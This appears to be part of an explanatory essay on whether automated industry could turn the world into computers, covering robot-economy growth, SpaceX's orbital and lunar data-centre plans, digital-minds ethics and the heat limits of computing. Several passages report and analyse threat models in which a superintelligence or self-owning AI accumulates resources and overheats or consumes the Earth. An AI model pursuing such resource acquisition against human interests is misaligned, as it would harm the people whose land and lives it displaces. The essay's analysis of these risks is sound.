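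The scenario's estimate of how fast the robot economy could grow is based partly on the observation that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. This is weak support, because cars can't build another car factory. Binder's calculation for the whole supply chain gives a similar doubling time, so the estimate doesn't depend on the car factory comparison.

Kokotajlo and colleagues have revised their dates several times. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a revision that moved autonomous coding to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all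 its human programmers than stop using it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that real progress has been at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, and calculates that a 75% pace would bring the automated coder in mid-2027. These comparisons provide little evidence about the robot economy, which appears in the story only in 2028.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan for avoiding the race. In the plan, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. The economy still roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The group evidently regards very fast automated growth as compatible with a good future, as long as people stay in control of it.

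### Who would buy the output?

A reader of Binder's first post asked who would be buying a car every other day. Companies produce things because someone ultimately wants them. The reader argued that as long as people keep control, the economy can grow only as fast as their desire for more.

Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But an economy that doubled every year would grow tenfold in about three years and four months. People may think of new luxuries, but their wants would also have to double every year to keep pace. Unmet wants therefore explain the start of an industrial explosion much better than its later stages.

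Companies can also be each other's customers. Alexander gives the example of one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. If a robot takes one tonne of steel to build and produces three tonnes before it wears out, the two companies can triple their output with every generation of robots, and each always has a buyer for what it makes. This growth doesn't require a human consumer, and the trade would still count as ordinary economic activity.

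But as Alexander himself points out, somebody has to start the two companies and leave them running. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and people ultimately own the shares, even if they hold them through a chain of funds. An owner who never receives a dividend or anything else of value has no reason to keep paying for steel and robots. Alexander can imagine a closed loop arising only by accident, or from small errors that add up when a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from its final customer. Such errors cost money, however, so competitors and shareholders would have a reason to correct them.

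Governments are more plausible buyers. In reply to the question about cars, another reader said that rival states could spend without limit on an arms race, or that a powerful group could try to remake the world to fit its religion or ideology. The first reader objected that these are special cases, not the normal continuation of today's economy. That is fair, but arms races are fairly common, and they don't require consumers to like the goods.

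AI systems could also become buyers. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some may effectively own themselves. An AI with a bank account and a goal of acquiring more computers would be a customer like any other. If it reinvested everything while human owners spent their dividends, its share of the economy would grow, as the saving country's did. The scenario would then depend on the goals of such AIs, as it did with Minsky's machine.

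The objection about buyers therefore refutes the simplest version of the story, in which ordinary companies chasing profits end up producing for nobody. The objection is much weaker if some owners want security, power or growth more than goods, or if the owners are not people.

### Owners, taxes and falling returns

Owners who want to enjoy their wealth will slow the growth. In Binder's calculation, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months instead of about every 12, and the goods and services people receive double at the same rate. Consumption on this scale hardly limits the expansion of industry, but it prevents the bleak result because people get ever more of what they want.

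Even owners who care only about consumption might postpone it. According to the turnpike theorem in economics, which Part 2 relies on, planners with a distant goal do best to build up general productive capacity first and switch to what they want near the end. Similarly, drivers on a long trip do best to head for the fast road first and leave it near their destination, whichever town that is. This resembles the agent that builds computers for years before starting its proof. Competition can keep delaying the switch, because a country that turns to consumption early falls behind its rivals.

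Governments could tax the machines and spend the money on people. In the example where capital produces its own worth every year and 10% of it wears out, a 50% tax on output would cut growth from 90% to 40% a year, and only a 90% tax would stop it. A tax could therefore make people very rich without ending the expansion, but it would need lasting political support. Binder notes that rulers with oil wells can ignore their people, and warns that full automation could put every state in that position.

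Regulation could stop the growth, but Binder doubts that the restrictions would last. If one American state bans the robots, factories move to the next, and if the United States bans them, China gets the larger industrial base. Any country that allowed them would be vastly richer within a few years. This argument is stronger for robots and steelworks, which many countries could build, than for advanced computing, where few companies can make the chips and export controls have already held one large country back.

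As an economy grows, each new factory also adds less than the one before, because producers use the best sites and ores first. These falling returns lower the output per unit of capital in the growth equation. In the same example, growth stops when capital produces only 10% of its own value each year, because repairs use all of that output. Binder's figures for metals suggest that falling returns would matter little over the first few doublings. Copper might become a serious problem at around ten times today's output, when miners would approach ores so poor that extraction could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Energy supply and heat removal set limits at larger scales.

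Research counteracts falling returns. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu name three ways AI could raise growth about tenfold: a workforce that can expand very quickly, a single large gain from automating many tasks quickly, and increasing returns to scale. Increasing returns mean that doubling every input more than doubles output. Twice as many factories and workers can make twice as many goods, and if some of the workers are researchers, their discoveries also make every factory more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu also weigh nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks.

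One objection in an older list from Open Philanthropy is that no part of the economy has shown explosive growth. Sales of AI computing power have since grown faster than Binder's automated economy would, but partly because AI computing has received a larger share of the world's investment. The world economy as a whole can't grow that way because it already receives all of that investment.

### When computing would serve only computing

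An industrial explosion would not automatically turn the world into computers. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, robots and computers together make up only a small part of output, and most of the rest is machinery, metals, energy and construction. The computers are there to control the other machines, so once every excavator and welding arm has enough computing power to do its job well, another steelworks may add more to growth than another data centre.

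Computing would take over only if it remained the best investment at the margin. Research is the most likely reason it would. If adding computers kept leading to better designs for chips, robots and power stations, and each discovery raised output by more than another steelworks would, firms that invested in computers would outgrow firms that invested in steelworks. A military advantage from having more AI could have the same effect. But research may also have diminishing returns, and a new chip design is useless until someone builds a factory to make it.

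People's share of output would also have to shrink faster than output grows. If output doubles every year, their share has to halve every year for their consumption to stay constant. A pension fund, a tax or a group of owners that kept a fixed 1% of output would receive an enormous and growing income. For computers to be used only to produce more computers, every such claim would have to be expropriated, lapse when its owners died, or belong to owners who always reinvested everything.

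Finally, the expansion would continue only if nobody in control ever decided that there was enough computing power. Rivals who fear one another may not be able to stop safely, since whoever stops first becomes weaker. If one country or company outgrew all the others, it would no longer need to keep building to protect itself, and whether it stopped would depend on what its leaders wanted the computers for.

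## People who want as much computation as possible

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought his AI company xAI in February 2026. His memo announcing the purchase described a route from today's data centres to a civilisation that uses the full power of the Sun. Musk, the richest person in the world, wants this outcome and controls a company that is working towards it. It would not require an AI to seize anything or an economy to stop serving its customers. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026) reports that Musk held 85.1% of the votes before SpaceX first sold shares to the public.

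### SpaceX's plan

SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI* reprints most of the memo. Musk argues that Earth cannot supply enough electricity for AI without hardship for communities and the environment, so SpaceX would launch up to a million solar-powered satellites that work as data centres. Its Starship rocket would fly every hour, carrying 200 tons. Launching a million tons of satellites a year, at 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, would add 100 gigawatts annually, and Musk sees a path to launching ten times that each year from Earth.

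In the next stage, factories on the Moon would build satellites from lunar material, and an electromagnetic launcher would send them into deep space, adding 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites a year. A terawatt is a trillion watts, and humanity now uses about 20 terawatts for all purposes.

Universe Today quotes Musk as calling the million satellites "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed classifying civilisations by the energy they use, and a Type II civilisation uses the entire output of its star. SpaceX repeated the aim to investors in the draft prospectus for its share sale, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), where it looks forward to a "perpetually expanding" spacefaring civilisation.

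### A millionth of the Sun

The first satellite model, AI1, will average 120 kilowatts of computing, according to SpaceX's product page *Starmind*. A million of them would provide 120 gigawatts, about twice what all the world's data centres drew in 2025, though a computer of that size would not consume a planet.

The lunar stage is thousands of times larger. Adding 1,000 terawatts a year would take more than eight billion AI1 satellites annually. Even at the 100 kilowatts per ton that Musk assumes, each year's satellites would weigh ten billion tons, roughly five times the world's yearly steel production.

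This would still be a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, which is about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. At 1,000 terawatts a year, it would take 380,000 years to build enough satellites to use a millionth of that. Musk also writes of harnessing a "non-trivial percentage" of the Sun's power, and even one per cent would take 3.8 billion years at that rate. The plan makes sense only if the factories also build more factories, and Musk mentions "self-growing bases on the Moon" in a passage quoted in *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026).

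The table starts from the point where SpaceX can already launch 1,000 terawatts a year and assumes that satellites never wear out.

| Yearly launches after that point | A millionth of the Sun's output | One per cent | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 1,000 terawatts | 380,000 years | 3.8 billion years | 380 billion years |
| Double every ten years | 147 years | 280 years | 346 years |
| Double every year | 18 years | 31 years | 38 years |

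The first row is impossible because satellites wear out. SpaceX estimates that its present ones remain useful for three to five years. If the new ones lasted five, a fleet launched at a constant rate would stop growing at 5,000 terawatts, short of a millionth of the Sun's output, because every later launch would only replace a dead satellite. Replacing satellites would add about 18 years to each figure if launches doubled every ten years, but only a few weeks if they doubled every year. The aim therefore depends almost entirely on whether machines can reproduce themselves on the Moon, which no one has tried.

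### Permission and doubts

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American satellite communications, for permission to operate a million satellites as orbital data centres. It also asked for an exemption from the usual deployment deadlines, according to the FCC's notice *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC approved the plan on 25 November but set deadlines anyway. SpaceX will lose the authorisation unless it has one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all million by 2040, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026).

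Getting from the second-to-last deadline to the last would require adding 250,000 satellites a year, not counting replacements. SpaceX's factory makes about 70 Starlink internet satellites a week, so production would have to rise almost 70-fold.

TechRadar's *This will be a great asset to America and the world* explains that the permission covers only the satellites' backup and emergency radio links. SpaceX must still submit a final debris plan before it can use orbits above 600 kilometres. About 17,000 satellites are in orbit today. Amazon, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had petitioned the FCC to refuse the application, partly because of the risk of collisions, according to Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). The FCC rejected their petitions.

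The hardware is at an early stage. In November 2025 SpaceX launched a test satellite carrying an AI server from the start-up Starcloud, Fortune (2026) reports. Deployment is due to start "as early as 2028" according to SpaceX's prospectus, or in late 2027 according to its product page. By May 2026 Starship had made 12 test flights but had not delivered a payload to orbit. All the world's rockets carried about 3,000 tons to orbit in 2025, by SpaceX's count, so a million tons a year would be more than 300 times as much.

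Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, predicted in February that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. An MIT expert quoted by Michigan Public (2026) thought a 100-megawatt data centre in space was feasible, but "certainly not in three years". Deutsche Bank regards the obstacles, such as getting rid of heat in a vacuum, as engineering problems more than physics problems. Musk had called AI in space a "no-brainer" in January, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*, but SpaceX warns investors in its prospectus that the project "may not achieve commercial viability".

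These doubts concern the first million satellites. The lunar factories depend on technologies that SpaceX says are unproven or do not yet exist, and the FCC's approval or a successful satellite would be only weak evidence that the factories can work.

### Profit, rivalry and discovery

Much of SpaceX's case to investors is commercial. It estimates a possible market of $28.5 trillion a year for its businesses, including $26.5 trillion for AI. It also argues that the companies that expand their computing fastest are best placed to win what it calls the AI race, so it faces the same kind of competitive pressure that can drive an automated economy. Some demand already exists. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use its ground-based data centres, although either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. But SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion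 in 2025, on revenue of $3.2 billion.

Musk also gives a scientific reason. Gerut quotes a line from the memo about building "a sentient sun to understand the Universe". The hope has some basis, since computers have already helped to prove mathematical results such as the four colour theorem. But that doesn't show how much computing science needs. Many questions depend on telescopes, particle accelerators or clinical trials, and a larger computer can't supply observations that nobody has made.

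The plan might protect Earth. SpaceX argues that solar panels in orbit produce more than five times as much energy per square metre as panels on the ground, and that AI should not exhaust the planet's resources. Orbiting data centres would also avoid objections from residents. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reports that American voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centres in the November midterms. Someone who fears the loss of farmland could therefore welcome the first stage. But the benefit to Earth shrinks if SpaceX adds satellites without closing data centres on the ground, and astronomers have good reason to object to a million more satellites in the sky.

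### Energy use as a good in itself

Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, go further and treat growing energy use as a sign that civilisation is heading in the right direction. The movement formed online in 2022. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote under the name Beff Jezos and later started a company that designs AI chips.

Verdon's argument borrows from physics. Living things take in energy that can do work and give it off as heat. The physicist Jeremy England proposed that some collections of matter, when driven by an outside source of energy, tend to arrange themselves in ways that absorb and release more of it. Verdon and other accelerationists extend this idea to markets, technology and intelligence. They conclude that the universe favours civilisations that capture ever more energy, that people should help the process along, and that it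 matters little whether the minds that continue it are biological.

Even if matter does tend towards greater energy use, it doesn't follow that greater energy use is good, just as ageing isn't good merely because bodies tend to age. A forest fire, for example, is not better than a living forest because it releases energy much faster.

A more ordinary defence is that people with plenty of energy can heat their homes, run hospitals and escape drudgery. The investor Marc Andreessen made this case in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), which proposes raising everyone to the energy use of rich countries and then increasing it a thousandfold. The first step would help billions of people, but the second is harder to justify by the same evidence because the link between energy and welfare weakens in rich countries. Iceland uses roughly eight times as much electricity per person as Denmark, largely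 to smelt aluminium, but its living standards are not proportionally higher.

### Predictions that sound like plans

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in the documentary *iHuman* (2019) that solar panels and data centres would quite probably cover the entire surface of the Earth. This was a prediction and partly a warning, though people often cite it as a statement of what AI developers want. In the same film, he said advanced AI might treat people the way people treat animals, whose permission they don't ask before building a motorway. He thought the future would be good for the AI in any case and that it would be nice if it were good for humans too.

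Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar remark on a podcast after visiting a data centre under construction in Texas. He guessed that "a lot of the world gets covered in data centers over time", but immediately added that he didn't know. The Daily Grail, whose commentary is hostile to technology billionaires, presents the guess as his vision of the future.

Solar farms covering the whole Earth, oceans included, would produce about 5,100 terawatts at the average of 10 watts per square metre used earlier. SpaceX's lunar programme would level off at almost the same power, 5,000 terawatts, with satellites that lasted five years. If the Moon factories worked, anyone who wanted that much computing could therefore have it without covering the Earth.

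The two remarks show that people who lead AI development can regard this outcome as a realistic possibility and keep building, though neither is evidence that Sutskever or Altman wants it. An executive who expects somebody to cover the land with data centres anyway may see little reason to hold back.

### Room for more minds

The moral case for vast computation starts from the possibility of digital minds, meaning programs that have experiences. If such minds could live well, more computers could support more good lives. Nobody knows how much computing a mind needs. If each needed one kilowatt, to take an illustrative figure, the million AI1 satellites could run 120 million minds, and 1,000 terawatts could run a trillion, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today.

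Bostrom worked out a much larger version in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He assumed that a computer built from the resources of one star could carry out 10^42 operations a second, and that a human mind needs 10^17, so each star could support 10^25 minds. The local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10^13 stars, which together could support 10^38 lives at a time. If every good life counts equally, each century of delay in colonising those stars wastes an enormous amount of happiness.

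Bostrom concluded from this argument that reducing risk matters more than building quickly, because the stars will last for billions of years. If the usable period is one billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, so lowering the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point is worth that delay. Someone who accepts the whole argument should therefore prefer a slow, safe expansion to a fast one that might put a machine like Minsky's in charge.

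In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom consider how the resulting population might share resources with humans. Digital minds could copy themselves in minutes, live thousands of times faster than people, and need no food or housing. Designers might also give them stronger or longer-lasting pleasures than a human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom call beings that turn resources into welfare so efficiently "super-beneficiaries". If the only aim is to maximise total welfare, such beings should get all resources, including those people need to survive.

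Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend giving all resources to digital minds. They compare that with giving digital minds 99.99% and leaving 0.01% for humans. The second division would be 99.99% as good for total welfare, and could be almost ideal for people because the economy would be so much larger. Humanity now uses about one two-billionth of the energy in 0.01% of the Sun's output. Taking that last share would therefore deprive people of everything for very little gain to the digital minds. The compromise depends on the builders getting beyond Earth, because if they had only one planet to fill, every farm they spared would be a noticeable loss to them.

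### Objections to the moral case

The computers might have no experiences. The philosopher John Searle argued that a simulated mind need not be a mind, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Supporters of integrated information theory hold that consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, and that ordinary computer chips have almost no consciousness, whatever program they run. Other philosophers reply that consciousness depends on how the parts of a mind work together. They argue that if surgeons could replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that did exactly the same job, it would be odd for the person's experience to vanish while their behaviour stayed the same.

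There is no agreed test for whether digital minds are conscious. Somebody who gives a trillion of them a 1% chance of being conscious gets an expected total of ten billion conscious minds, which is more than the number of people alive. On a simple calculation, even that small chance could justify replacing humanity. Many people would take this as a reason to distrust the calculation, since humanity would certainly be lost and the digital minds might not be conscious.

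Others deny that more good lives always make the world better. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that adding up welfare leads to the "Repugnant Conclusion" that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. A designer of computer minds could face this choice directly. Suppose that a rich and varied mind needs a kilowatt and has a welfare of 100, while a very simple one needs a watt and has a welfare of 1. A kilowatt could then run a thousand simple minds, with a total welfare of 1,000, so a designer who wanted to maximise the total would fill the satellites with them. It is also unclear whether running the same happy afternoon a million times is a million times as good as running it once.

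Present people also have claims that possible people lack. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued that we should make people happy but can be neutral about creating more happy people. Taking a family's land for a data centre harms the family, but nobody is harmed if a digital mind is never created. Even people who reject Narveson's view can believe the family has a right to its home. Few people think a couple with one child should have to give up their house to a couple who plan to have ten children.

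The digital minds could also suffer, a possibility Bostrom raised under the name "mind crime". If a suffering mind is ten times as bad as a happy one is good, the total value is positive only when fewer than one mind in 11 suffers. A program that mistakenly causes suffering can run in a billion copies before anyone notices. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it.

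None of these objections proves that digital minds would be worthless. A society that found good evidence of happy minds in computers would have reason to make room for some of them. But the objections are strong reasons not to give up inhabited land or living people for minds whose existence, happiness and number are all guesses, particularly as Shulman and Bostrom's compromise leaves room for both people and digital minds.

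### Computing for someone and computing for a score

A company that designs medicines, a mathematician and a happy digital mind would all get something from computing. A person could also want more computing or energy for its own sake, as a player wants a higher score. If engineers found a way to do all the same work with a tenth of the energy, anyone who cared about the work would be pleased. But for someone who wanted to move up the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by their energy use, the nine-tenths drop would be a setback unless they found another use for the energy.

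Musk has given both sorts of reason. In the memo he promised AI services for billions of people. At a SpaceX presentation in June 2026, according to a transcript in the Singju Post, he said the company meant to climb the Kardashev scale and become a "respectable civilization", so that visiting aliens would not find humanity's use of the Sun "totally pathetic". He was joking, at least in part. The scale classifies civilisations by their energy use and does not measure whether anyone in them is happy.

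Part of Musk's pay depends on a similar number. He will receive up to 60.4 million shares if SpaceX runs data centres in space with at least 100 terawatts of computing capacity and meets targets for its market value, as Kerber (2026) reported from excerpts of the company's registration statement. The capacity target, which applies regardless of what the computers are used for, is five times humanity's present energy use and more than 800 times what the million approved satellites would provide.

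The market-value targets limit this, because investors have to believe that somebody will pay for the computing. But an owner rich enough to build without investors or customers could keep adding satellites just to have more computing power.

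## Physical limits on converting matter and energy into computers

A computer turns nearly all the energy it uses into heat. A planet has to get hotter to shed more heat, so enough computing on its surface would make it too hot for people.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At 300 K, or 27 °C, this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. After a reset to 0, a memory cell holds no trace of whether it held a 0 or a 1 before, but that uncertainty can't vanish, so it moves into the surroundings as heat. The limit is proportional to temperature, so the minimum energy to erase a bit at 30 K is a tenth of that at 300 K.

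An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts and carries out about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That is 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation, roughly 240 million times the Landauer limit.

This comparison exaggerates the chip's distance from the limit, because an arithmetic operation erases far more than one bit. An AND gate, one of the basic parts of a processor, turns two bits into one and loses about 1.2 bits of information each time if its inputs are random. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes hundreds or thousands of gates. If one operation erases 1,000 bits, the minimum energy is 2.9 × 10^-18 joules, and the chip uses about 240,000 times as much. Engineers could then double the efficiency about 18 more times before reaching the limit.

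Computers might get past Landauer's limit, since it applies only to erasing bits. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, describe a reversible computer that keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns its memory to the starting state without erasing anything. It would still have to erase bits to create blank memory and to correct errors. The method also takes extra memory and time, and no reversible computer yet does the work of a commercial AI chip.

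The ultimate limits are much further away. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* derives them from the speed of light, the quantum scale and the strength of gravity. A system with energy E can pass through at most 2E/πħ distinct states a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. By Einstein's formula, one kilogram of matter has an energy of 9 × 10^16 joules, enough for about 5 × 10^50 states a second. A machine that used all of that energy would resemble a contained nuclear explosion. Lloyd warns that there is no guarantee anybody will ever reach these limits, so we can infer very little from them about what computronium would be like in practice.

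### How much heat the Earth can lose

The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space as infrared light. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, or one six-thousandth of that amount. If people or machines release extra heat, the surface warms until it radiates the extra heat as well.

The power a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so 1% more heat needs a temperature only about a quarter of a per cent higher. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this law to estimate the warming:

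ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/P)^(1/4) − 1]

T₀ is the present average surface temperature, about 288 K, Q is the added heat and P is the sunlight absorbed. When Q is 1% of P, the surface warms by about 0.7 °C. Balbi and Lingam compared the formula with detailed climate simulations for heavily industrialised regions. The formula gave 0.36 °C and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C, so the formula is roughly right but a little low.

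Feedbacks would increase the warming. Heat equal to 1% of the absorbed sunlight is 2.4 watts per square metre, close to the 2.7 watts that Balbi and Lingam give for the present greenhouse effect of human emissions. If the climate responded to both in the same way, the eventual warming would be nearer 2 °C than 0.7 °C. Our waste heat today is only 0.04 watts per square metre, so it is not the main concern of climate scientists.

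The table gives how many years it would take for humanity's energy use, starting from 2 × 10^13 watts, to cause four levels of heating. It assumes all the energy is new heat and ignores feedbacks and greenhouse gases.

| Growth in energy use | 0.7 °C of warming | 6 °C | 12 °C | Surface at 100 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 410 | 630 | 700 | 930 |
| 3% a year | 140 | 210 | 240 | 310 |
| 10% a year | 43 | 66 | 73 | 98 |
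| 100% a year | 6 | 9 | 10 | 13 |

Balbi and Lingam take the figure of 6 °C from ecological models in which rapid warming of that size causes a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At 12 °C, heat stress could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for people and most other mammals.

Balbi and Lingam conclude that a technological species on a planet like ours would lose habitable conditions in less than about 1,000 years if its energy use grew by 1% a year. The physicist Tom Murphy estimates that at 2.3% a year, the Earth would give off as much energy as the Sun by the year 3410, a figure repeated in DSHR's Blog's *The Kelvin Limit* (2026). Nobody expects that to happen, but these calculations are useful because they show when steady growth in energy use on Earth would have to end, even if the energy is clean and the fuel never runs out.

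Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate a much earlier date. They calculate the time until the surface reaches 100 °C as about 10 divided by the growth rate, which gives 333 years at 3% and 67 years at 15%. They chose 15% because they say AI's electricity use has recently grown at that rate, but their figure for that use, 1.5% of world electricity, appears to cover all data centres.

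The 67-year figure is misleading because Nachtrieb and Smith apply the growth rate of data centres to all the energy humanity uses, including the fuel in cars and boilers. Data centres drew an average of about 55 gigawatts in 2025. At the same growth rate, they would take 39 years to use as much energy as all of humanity does now, and only then would the 67 years begin. The formula also seems to start from an Earth without a greenhouse effect, at about −18 °C. Starting from the real average of 15 °C would shorten the 67 years to about 62. DSHR's Blog points out that people would be dead long before the oceans boiled.

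About 1.7 trillion H100s, some 85,000 times the present world stock, would give off heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Better chips could do far more computing for the same heat, but they wouldn't raise the limit on heat itself. The Earth could therefore support an enormous amount of computing and stay habitable, provided that somebody stops its growth.

### Fuel, reactors and solar panels

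The table is right for coal, gas, uranium and fusion fuel, because their energy would have stayed in the fuel if nobody had used it. Burning coal and gas also adds carbon dioxide, which now warms the planet far more than the heat from burning them does. A nuclear reactor avoids the carbon dioxide but still releases heat. If it turns a third of its heat into electricity, it releases 60 units of heat for every 20 units of electricity, including the heat from the electricity.

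A solar panel mostly uses sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. It adds heat only to the extent that it is darker than the surface it covers. Suppose that 100 units of sunlight fall on a bright desert, which reflects 35 and absorbs 65. A panel there might reflect 5 and absorb 95, turning 20 of them into electricity that becomes heat wherever people use it. The extra heat is 30 units, half as much as the reactor adds. If the same panel floats on the sea, which reflects only about 6 units, the extra heat is one unit.

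Wind, hydroelectric and tidal power may add no direct heat, according to Balbi and Lingam, but whether they could supply a fast-growing civilisation is an open question. Satellites that collect sunlight and beam the power down to Earth would heat the planet just as a reactor does, because that sunlight would otherwise have missed it.

Solar power on Earth is also limited by the amount of sunlight that arrives. Panels covering the whole planet would supply about 250 times what humanity uses now, but they would also darken the planet and warm it. In Balbi and Lingam's limiting case, where the panels absorb all the sunlight, the calculated warming is about 27 °C.

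### Could an AI's industry overheat the Earth?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence could kill people as a side effect of its industry, because its power stations and computers would release more heat than the Earth can lose at a survivable temperature. *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's companion site, says that rushing to build AI would most likely produce one that consumes the Earth for resources. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the same site, reprints a parable by Soares in which the AI burns the biosphere as fuel, takes hydrogen out of the Sun to fuse it more efficiently, and spends much of the energy on fast calculations.

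The overheating claim is physically correct, but how soon it could happen depends on how fast the AI's industry grows. For waste heat to warm the Earth by 12 °C within 50 years, total energy use would have to grow by 15% a year. The same warming within 20 years would require growth of 42% a year, and within ten years, energy use would have to double annually. World energy use has grown by only about 2.1% a year since 1964, according to Nachtrieb and Smith.

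The claim therefore depends on robots that build more robots and power stations, the feedback loop described in *The industrial explosion*. In Binder's model, the first two doublings of energy production take about six years. If production then kept doubling every two years, the warming would reach 12 °C about 22 years from the start. An AI that started with only the power of today's data centres would need eight or nine more doublings.

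Overheating the Earth with waste heat would also require fusion power or another equally large source of energy. Nachtrieb and Smith put the world's remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium at about 644,000 exajoules (an exajoule is 10^18 joules). Using energy fast enough to warm the surface by 12 °C would exhaust all of this in about a year. At the same rate, the oceans' deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, would last for more than 20 million years. Laboratory fusion reactions have released more energy than the lasers delivered to the fuel, but nobody runs a commercial fusion power station.

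*But why would the AI kill us?* also raises the possibility that machines would burn the biosphere for energy. This would raise temperatures much less. The biosphere's chemical energy equals about 24 years of humanity's energy use. Burning it all within a year would release heat equal to 0.4% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and people would die from lack of food rather than from the heat.

An AI running on ordinary chips would have its own reason not to let the oceans boil, because most processors shut down at around 100 °C to prevent damage. But 12 °C of warming would have little effect on a data centre, so protecting its hardware would not require an AI to stop early enough to save people.

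How much an AI would lose by stopping in time depends on its alternatives. If it limited its energy use to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, it would still have 60 times the energy humanity uses now. It would give up about four doublings of its industry on Earth compared with an AI that kept growing until it had warmed the planet by 12 °C. If it had already started building in space, the loss would be small and perhaps temporary, so even a slight concern for people might make it stop.

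### Cooling computers in space

A computer on Earth can pass its heat to air or water, but in a vacuum it can only radiate it. A perfect radiator at 300 K emits about 460 watts per square metre from each side, so a satellite that uses 120 kilowatts, like the ones SpaceX plans, needs at least 130 square metres of two-sided radiator. In practice it needs more, because sunlight and the warm Earth also heat the radiator. A hotter radiator can be smaller, since each side emits about 1,100 watts per square metre at 373 K, but the chips must then run at the temperature of boiling water or use a heat pump to move their heat to the hotter radiator.

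These limits still allow very large computers in space, as long as the radiators grow with them. The largest proposal is a Dyson sphere, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, which would catch all the light of a star. A solid shell would be unstable, and no known material could support it. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) instead choose a Dyson swarm, a vast number of collectors in separate orbits. Very thin mirrors would focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells.

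A complete swarm around the Sun would have 3.8 × 10^26 watts of power. Chips as efficient as the H100 could perform about 5 × 10^38 operations a second with that power. Reaching Bostrom's figure of 10^42 for a computer built from the resources of one star would therefore require chips roughly 2,000 times as efficient, which seems well within the limit given by Landauer's formula.

All that energy has to leave as heat. If the swarm covered a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun and radiated only outwards, it would settle at about 394 K (121 °C). To run at 300 K, it would have to be 1.7 times as far out. At 30 K, it could erase ten times as many bits with the same energy as at 300 K, but each square metre would radiate only a ten-thousandth as much heat. The sphere would therefore need 10,000 times the area, which would put it far beyond the orbit of Neptune.

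A matrioshka brain, which the computer scientist Robert Bradbury proposed in 1997, arranges several such shells inside one another like Russian dolls. The innermost shell runs hot, and each of the others runs on the waste heat of the one inside it and gives off cooler heat. This spreads the work among machines suited to different temperatures. Everything the star emits must still leave through the outermost shell, so the extra shells don't increase the total energy, and the outermost shell's temperature limits how many bits the whole system can erase.

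### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg propose using the planet Mercury as material for the swarm. Half its mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would provide 3.9 kilograms per square metre, enough for a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. A thin film on a frame of struts could be much lighter.

The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Machines use the power to mine rock, throw it into space and make it into more collectors, which beam their power back to the mines. Armstrong and Sandberg make four further assumptions:

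- A third of the sunlight that falls on the collectors reaches Mercury as usable power.
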